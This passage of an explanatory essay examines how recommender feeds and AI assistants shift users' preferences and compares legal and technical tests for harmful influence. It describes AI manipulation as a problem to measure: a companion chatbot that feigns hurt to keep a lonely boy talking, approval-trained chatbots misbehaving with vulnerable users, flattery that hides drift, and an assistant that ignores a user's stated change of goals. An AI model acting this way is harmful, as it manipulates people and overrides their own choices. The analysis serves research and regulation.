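The method differs from a budget when a change is a side effect. Suppose the system could take her to lively concerts that her original self would score at 6 throughout, but that would also transform her taste. The concerts score 60, so the system chooses them no matter how much they change her, while a strict budget might forbid them. For the same reason, the system would also choose a political feed that she enjoys from the first day but that slowly turns her into an extremist.

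Farquhar and colleagues therefore add a condition they call stability, which requires that unintended influence be unlikely to do harm. They compare something stable to a puzzle box, which opens easily if someone presses the right spots but survives being used as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since most people can think critically while influences pull them in many directions. But in the experiment on X's feed, an ordinary ranking algorithm moved some users' political priorities, which is a reason to test stability for each product. Researchers can show that something is unstable by finding one ordinary action that does damage, but nobody has a general way to prove that it is stable.

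The required score is also hard to estimate. It is the score for a user who receives new recommendations for months while her tastes develop as if she had received the default ones, and no such user exists. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that experiments cannot identify these effects beyond a single step. So a company would have to rely on a causal model of how its users' tastes develop, and an auditor would have to trust that model.

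### The cost of holding on to the past

Several of these rules avoid harmful influence by tying a system to what a person wanted earlier. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, by researchers at Google DeepMind, uses equations and simulations to estimate the possible downsides of doing this. Each of 1,000 simulated users has a personal assistant that keeps a running estimate of her values. At every step, the estimate moves part of the way towards her current values, and her values move part of the way towards the estimate. Her friends and experience also influence her values. Conditions in society keep changing, and users do best when their values fit those conditions.

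For one user and a steady change in conditions, her values settle at a constant distance behind the ones that would suit her best:

lag = v × (α + λ) / (λ × w)

Here v is how fast conditions change, α is how strongly the assistant influences her, λ is how fast the assistant updates its estimate, and w is how fast she learns from experience.

With the researchers' default values (α = λ = 0.1 and w = 0.05), the lag is 40v, twice what it would be without the assistant's pull. Raising α to 0.5 increases the lag to 120v. If the assistant instead pulls at the default strength but updates five times as fast, the lag falls to 24v.

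She may never notice the problem, because the gap between her values and the assistant's estimate is v/λ, or 10v with the default settings, however strongly the assistant pulls. The researchers assume that people use an assistant more when it matches their values, so she keeps relying on hers while both fall further behind. They call this a trust trap. Flattery makes it worse by hiding even this small gap.

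The simulations also included sudden changes, like those a new technology or an ecological crisis might bring to a society. After a very large change, users with a weak pull (α of 0.1) recovered quickly, while those with a strong pull (α of 0.5) stayed badly adapted and kept using their assistants. Recovery was especially slow when a strong pull was combined with slow updating.

The damage can spread if institutions follow public opinion. Suppose institutions move towards people's average values as fast as people learn from experience. By the researchers' formula, society then changes at half the speed that outside forces alone would produce, even if assistants exert no pull. At the default settings, it changes at a third of that speed.

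As a remedy, the researchers propose both weakening the pull when a user's values fit her circumstances badly and updating the estimate faster. If only the pull weakens, the outdated estimate starts dragging her back once the pull returns. But fast updating may make an assistant's behaviour swing back and forth. No real assistant knows which values would suit a person's circumstances, so developers would need indirect signals.

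The finding that a stronger pull does more harm follows almost directly from the assumptions that the assistant can only pull users towards their past and that whatever society is moving towards is right. The researchers admit that the model therefore cannot distinguish helpful change from harmful change. If a society were abandoning human rights, an assistant that held people to their earlier values might protect those rights. The simulations are more useful for showing how the pull, the updating rate and misplaced trust combine than for predicting how much harm would occur.

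A system can also perform badly because its information is old, even if it doesn't influence anyone. *PEARL* (2026) simulated ten users whose tastes suddenly reversed after a system had learned from 500 interactions. After the reversal, a system that always recommended the option it rated highest scored 0.711, while one that experimented more when its predictions failed scored 0.848. Failed predictions are a practical sign that someone's tastes have changed, but they don't show whether she developed a new interest on her own or another app led her to it.

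Training without any outside data can also cause lock-in. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) models a generator of text or images that learns from its own output. Users pick their favourites, the company trains the next version on those picks, and users' tastes drift towards what that version produces. If the company uses no other data, any item with a sufficient head start eventually dominates the output, and users come to prefer it.

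The process can be quick. Suppose two styles have shares of 55% and 45%, and each round multiplies the odds in favour of the more popular one by 1.2. Its share reaches about 88% after ten rounds and 98% after twenty. Nearly everyone ends up preferring the style that began with a small lead, although the company gave users more of what they chose in each round.

Mixing in enough reference data from outside the loop prevents this. Wei and colleagues prove that, with a large enough share of such data, the model and its users always settle in the same place. They also offer a method for choosing reference data that preserves variety at the lowest cost. In their model, however, users end up in that place no matter what they wanted at the start, so the company determines what they come to like by choosing which reference data to use and how much.

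## The tests compared on four examples

Judges, regulators and alignment researchers developed their tests for different purposes, but anyone can try them on the same cases. These four are invented:

- A video feed ranks posts by predicted clicks. Over a year, a 30-year-old woman goes from clicking on a fifth of the provocative posts she sees to clicking on most of them. She enjoys the feed, and its "not interested" button works.
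- A lonely 14-year-old boy talks to a companion chatbot every night. It brings up things he has confided and sounds hurt when he says goodbye. After six months he has stopped seeing the few friends he had.
- A 45-year-old man who supports rent control asks an assistant whether his city should introduce it. The assistant gives him accurate evidence, including the best evidence for his own side, and he comes to oppose rent control.
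- Five years ago a woman told her assistant that she wanted to become a partner at her law firm. It still picks her news, courses and job adverts accordingly. She has told it twice that she is thinking of leaving the law, and each time it acknowledged this and carried on as before.

No court has decided any of these cases, so the table gives the most natural reading of each test. "Caught" means the influence fails the test, and "spared" means it passes. The table shows each test's result whether or not the test binds private companies. For the influence budget, the baseline is life without the product, and the budget is tight enough to catch the feed.

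| Test | Provocative feed | Companion chatbot | Accurate argument | Five-year-old profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German personality right | Undecided | Caught | Spared | Caught |
| Child-development test | Spared | Caught | Spared | Spared |
| Improper pressure | Spared | Caught | Spared | Spared |
| Impermissible alteration | Undecided | Caught | Spared | Spared |
| EU manipulation ban | Spared | Caught | Spared | Spared |
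| Ammann's criterion | Undecided | Caught | Spared | Caught |
| Influence budget | Caught | Caught | Caught | Caught |

### Where the verdicts differ

All seven tests flag the chatbot, so that example doesn't help in choosing between them. Only the influence budget flags the argument about rent control, because it measures only how far someone has moved from the baseline. If the argument moves the man as far as the feed moves the woman, and neither moves back, the argument and the feed use up the same amount of the budget. Kanwal and Tran could avoid this by taking a human tutor as the baseline, as they suggest for education. But a designer would then have to decide in advance that the conversation counts as education, which is close to what the test was supposed to establish.

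The tests' results differ most on the feed. It puts no pressure on the woman, and a taste for provocation is probably not the significant harm that the EU ban requires. Three tests leave the case undecided, mainly because she never chose her new taste but nothing stops her from giving it up. To find impermissible alteration, a court would also have to decide whether a taste counts as a thought. Franklin and colleagues distinguish permissible preference change from outright manipulation, and the feed doesn't clearly fit either description.

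The old profile passes four of the five legal tests, although it may affect the lawyer's life more than the feed affects its user. It passes because the assistant hasn't pressured or deceived her or altered her thoughts. The German right protects her only if judges extend their 2019 ruling on the right to be forgotten to what a system shows a person about herself. The profile fails Ammann's criterion because she counts blocking a legitimate change as a harm.

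The budget flags the profile because the lawyer would probably have changed without the assistant, so by staying the same she departs from the baseline. If the company surveyed her at the start and again after five years, it might find no change and conclude that its product had no influence.

The profile passes the child-development test only because the lawyer is an adult. An assistant that held a 17-year-old to what she wanted at 12 would be one of the clearest failures.

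### What the tests share

Changing one fact at a time helps show what the verdicts depend on. Suppose the chatbot never sounds hurt and is just good company, but the boy still drops his friends. Improper pressure and a breach of the EU ban become much harder to show, because nothing is wrong with the chatbot's methods. If the user is instead a 40-year-old man, the child-development test no longer applies. The EU's separate ban on exploiting vulnerabilities probably doesn't either, since it covers vulnerability due to age but not loneliness.

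Power can change how the accurate argument fares under the tests. Suppose the man has to use the assistant at work, and his manager, who campaigns against rent control, can read the conversations. He may find it as hard to disagree as the Greek airmen found walking away from their officers, even though every statement is still true. In the lawyer's case, the ability to revise matters most. If she could delete her old ambition from a settings page and the assistant then followed her new one, the assistant would probably be acceptable under both Ammann's criterion and the German right.

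Means, power, vulnerability and the ability to revise therefore affect most of the verdicts. They affect the influence budget's verdict only through the size of the change.

### Where they part

The budget and the child-development test mainly assess outcomes, while improper pressure and Ammann's criterion assess the process. The boy's isolation passes a pure process test if every conversation was honest and he could have stopped. A pure outcome test may rule out an honest argument because it persuaded someone.

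The tests also cover different periods of time. The EU ban on manipulative techniques requires an impaired decision, and the boy makes a small decision every night when he keeps talking. The German right and the child-development test can be applied to the whole six months, which suits slow influence better but requires much more evidence.

The EU ban and Shaheed's question about concealment both refer to intention, but the Strasbourg judges did not require it. In *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, a survey of ways to use law in designing AI systems, Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) warn that legal concepts such as intent may not suit software.

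A test based only on effects goes too far the other way, as the budget does with the rent-control argument. For software, it seems more useful to ask whether the company knew or should have known about an effect and could have avoided it at reasonable cost.

### No neutral baseline

One objection to all these tests is that courts have no neutral baseline, because something else would have shaped the woman's tastes if the feed had not.

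The best reply is that a judge can compare the product with a version the company could have offered, without having to imagine the boy's life without chatbots. She can ask whether he would be less isolated if the same chatbot had let him say goodnight. American courts already ask something similar in many product cases, when they consider whether the manufacturer could have used a safer design. The comparison isn't neutral, but it concerns something the company controlled and can test by experiment.

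This helps less with the feed, because there are many other ways to rank videos, and each would give the woman slightly different tastes. Cheong's *Manipulative Technologies, Privacy, and Free Speech Values* describes a substitute from the legal scholar David Strauss, which is to ask whether an impartial observer, given the information available, could still make a free choice. This works for rent control, since an observer can check the evidence and notice what is missing, but not for a taste in videos, which contains no claim to check.

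### A state with preferences of its own

A government that polices how preferences form may end up imposing its own. China's 2023 rules on generative AI, which Cheong discusses, require services to uphold "core socialist values". According to figures that ODIHR cites, 71% of the world's population lived under autocratic governments in 2023, up from 50% twenty years earlier. A power to correct citizens' preferences would be dangerous in many autocratic countries.

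Democracies can misuse such a power too. Cheong imagines American states forbidding AI systems from telling users about abortion clinics. *AI and the First Amendment* (Barthold, 2026) argues that treating AI output as speech is clearly better than letting the government decide what AI may say. In June 2026 a federal appeals court ruled in favor of an Ohio law that restricts minors' use of social media. Masnick (2026), writing on the technology blog Techdirt, called the ruling a victory for moral panic and objected that the judges opened with horror stories and left out evidence that complicates them.

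The best reply is that the state can regulate methods without choosing what people conclude, and can follow the same rules itself. A ban on pleading applies equally to a chatbot that promotes religion and one that promotes atheism, whereas a rule about which tastes are healthy is not neutral in this way. Cheong points out that a rule like China's would count as impermissible viewpoint discrimination in the United States.

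That protection has gaps, because governments can also use funding to influence people. In 1991 the US Supreme Court let the government bar family-planning clinics it funded from counselling patients on abortion. It later struck down a rule that required funded organisations to adopt a policy against prostitution. The difference between the two rules is subtle, and an education ministry that buys the same AI assistant for every school could influence millions of pupils through the contract alone.

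Leaving everything to companies isn't neutral either. ODIHR notes that private firms develop these systems largely outside democratic oversight. The objection is a serious problem for an influence budget, because somebody has to choose the baseline, and for applying the child-development test to adults. It is a minor problem for rules against deception and pressure.

### Free speech

Most of what these tests restrict is words or choices about whose words to show. The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects both from government restriction, and companies have relied on it to defend feeds and chatbots.

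A California law, SB 976, bars platforms from giving under-18s feeds based on their past behaviour unless a parent consents. Stanciuc (2026), in *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law*, reports that Meta, TikTok and YouTube asked a federal court to suspend the law. The companies cited a 2024 Supreme Court ruling that protects platforms' choices about which content to allow. Judge Edward Davila refused in August 2026, calling a personalised feed "merely a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests". He reasoned that a platform makes a value judgment when it bans videos about self-harm, but not when it promotes cat videos because software predicts the user will watch them.

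Comparing a feed to a mirror conflicts with the view that feeds change people, because a mirror doesn't change the person looking into it. If California could prove that feeds create the interests they serve, it would have a better reason to regulate them, and the judge's description would no longer fit. His main argument would still hold, however, because software can change someone's tastes without expressing any opinion.

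Users have speech rights too, including a right to receive ideas. In *California’s “Addictive Feeds” Law Violates Teens’ First Amendment Rights*, Mackey (2026) explains the position of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. The group told the appeals court that the law also violates the rights of teenagers, who rely on recommendations to find what other people have posted. This argument is harder to answer than the companies' claim, because a teenager with a rare illness may need the feed to find others who have it, whether or not the platform meant to express anything by recommending them. MediaPost's *Platforms Push Appeals Court To Block Restrictions On Recommendations* (2026) describes the companies' request to the appeals court that September.

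The law on chatbots is even less settled. Columbia Journalism Review's *Does AI have speech rights?* explains that technology companies compare chatbot output to video games and content moderation, both of which courts have protected, but that no court has yet given definitive guidance. Some opponents reply that a language model combines words by probability and has no intent to communicate. That reply doesn't account for listeners, who may learn from the words however they were produced.

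In *Speech Technologies Change, But Robust First Amendment Principles Must Not*, Calvert (2026) wants courts to keep applying the strong protection they gave violent video games in 2011. A federal court in New York applied the same reasoning to selection by software in 2014, when it threw out a claim that the search engine Baidu suppressed material about democracy in China. The court regarded the search rankings as editorial judgments.

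The best reply is that free speech has never protected every method of influence. American governments can ban misleading advertising. They can also restrict truthful advertising if the restriction directly advances a substantial public interest and goes no further than necessary. A chatbot that fakes distress to keep a customer using a commercial product arguably misleads him, though no court has settled this. Cheong would also give AI providers less protection than individual speakers, partly because a few companies dominate the industry.

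The objection succeeds against the influence budget. A law that penalised an assistant for persuading a man with accurate evidence would restrict speech because it was persuasive, and would deprive him of evidence he had asked for.

### Proving causation for one person

In a civil case, a plaintiff usually has to show that the defendant's conduct more likely than not caused the harm. Good evidence about a whole population often falls short of that. Suppose again that 21% of users come to want an assistant more while liking it less when it is cold, and 25.3% do when it is warm. If warmth never prevents this pattern in anyone, the share of cases among the warm assistant's users that warmth caused is

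(25.3 − 21) / 25.3 ≈ 17%

About five in six of these users would have shown the pattern anyway, and no user can prove that she is one of those who would not have. The odds would favour an individual plaintiff only if the rate with the warm version were above 42%, twice the rate with the cold one. Details of her own case, such as a record of the chatbot telling her to avoid her friends, could improve her chances, but a slow change of taste rarely leaves such a record.

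Some claims do reach court despite Section 230, the federal statute under which American platforms are generally not liable for what their users post. Law360's *Meta Loses Appeal Days Before Social Media Trial Begins* reports that in August 2026 a federal appeals court turned away Meta's appeal in litigation over social media addiction. The judges said that Section 230 can be a defence to liability but doesn't make a company immune from being sued. The plaintiffs still have to prove causation.

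The best reply is to stop relying on individual plaintiffs. German media reviewers and European consumer authorities already act on likely effects without identifying a victim. A regulator with the same figures could conclude that warmth produces about 43,000 extra cases per million users and require a redesign. This would protect future users but not compensate the boy in the example.

### Small shifts across millions

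Suppose 40 million voters use the assistant that discussed rent control, and its accurate arguments lead one in 200 of them to switch parties, all in the same direction. That is 200,000 people, and because each takes a vote from one party and gives it to the other, the margin changes by 400,000. None of them has a complaint, since they all heard good evidence and made up their own minds, but it is still uncomfortable that one company's product could decide a close election.

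Something similar can happen to culture. Kanwal and Tran cite research in which generative AI improved individuals' creative work but made the work less varied as a whole. Readers lost some variety, though no one had wronged them.

Courts are not well suited to harms of this kind. Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits* reports that in November 2026 a California appeals court refused to revive four school districts' negligence and nuisance claims over children's mental health. The court refused even though a school, which deals with the effects on hundreds of pupils at once, might seem a good plaintiff.

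The best reply is that a harm can justify regulation even if it wrongs nobody in particular. Many countries limit how much of the media one company may own, without first having to show that its newspapers lied. The same reasoning supports competition among several assistants and a requirement that large providers publish how their products shift opinion overall. Cheong recommends public investment in small AI systems to diversify people's sources of information. Kanwal and Tran think requirements should become stricter as a system's influence grows.

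These proposals are sensible, but they are additions to the seven tests, which all judge what happens to a person. The objection is therefore correct about the current tests. The assistant in the election example could pass six of them in every conversation.

### Checks a developer can run

Kolt and colleagues propose designing AI systems to follow legal rules even where the rules don't formally apply. They treat law as a minimum standard for behaviour and call for evaluations of how well systems comply in realistic settings. Several of the factors the tests share could become such evaluations.

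To check the means of influence, a developer can have simulated users say goodbye, disagree or ask to stop, and count how often the system pleads, invents facts or conceals what it is doing. This requires a large set of transcripts, including conversations that continue over several weeks. If n independent attempts produce no failures, the developer can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below 3/n. For example, after 3,000 goodbyes without pleading, the developer can be fairly sure that the chatbot pleads in fewer than 1 in 1,000 goodbyes.

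That figure is an average over all users. If 2% of the simulated users are lonely or gullible, only 60 of the goodbyes come from them, so the developer can rule out only rates above one in 20 for this group. Chatbots trained on user approval have learned to misbehave with a minority like this, so each vulnerable group needs its own test.

For real users, the developer needs to know who is vulnerable, and this information is sensitive. Software that infers loneliness from conversations could be used to exploit lonely people as well as to protect them. Volunteers who answer a questionnaire are a safer source. Prégent and Grinbaum (2026), in *Developing Competency in AI Ethics*, train developers to look for conflicts like this, where a measure that serves one ethical requirement undermines another.

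The ability to revise is easier to check. A tester tells the system that a preference has changed and measures how long its output takes to reflect the change. For the lawyer's assistant, the tester would track the weekly share of job adverts that still assume she wants to become a partner. Outside researchers can do this with test accounts. The check should also include users who have asked the system to hold them to an earlier plan. Otherwise, assistants that give in too easily will score well.

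Power depends on a user's circumstances as well as on the software, so a developer would need to survey where else people get their information and find out whether an employer or school requires them to use the product. For political questions, the developer could ask reviewers from opposing sides whether an answer includes their best arguments. Wu and colleagues recommend measuring the direction and size of belief change, not just whether users accept an answer, because people can change their views a lot without switching sides. Pooling these measurements over many users would also show whether an assistant shifts opinion in one direction.

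Someone independent should review the results. Cheong models this review on the ethics boards that approve research on human subjects at American universities. Researchers have to explain the risks to participants, obtain their consent and report unexpected problems, and the board keeps reviewing the study while it runs. AI users are in a similar position, because the company knows far more than they do. But a board paid by the company may not be very independent, and products change much faster than research protocols. Another danger, which Prégent and Grinbaum acknowledge, is that people complete a checklist and assume they have met the requirement. One measure in their own collection is for organisations to address "unacceptable manipulative practices", but a board can do this only if it knows which practices are unacceptable.

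Testing for lasting change is the most expensive, because it takes a randomized experiment that runs for many months. A short trial isn't enough, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that AI content tends to be more persuasive to people who use a system for longer and in more personal ways. The developer should ask participants at the start of the experiment which changes they would welcome.

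A company could use the same results to make its product better at changing people. Carroll and colleagues point out that this is already easy, because developers can reward a system for the influence they want. Avoiding unwanted influence is harder, and a company that doesn't measure preference change can still cause it. The company should still keep the results out of its system's training objective.

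The provocative feed would pass all the quicker checks. It contains no pleas or false statements, and its "not interested" button works. Only the long experiment would show that the feed had changed what the woman likes, and the company would still have to decide whether that change was acceptable.
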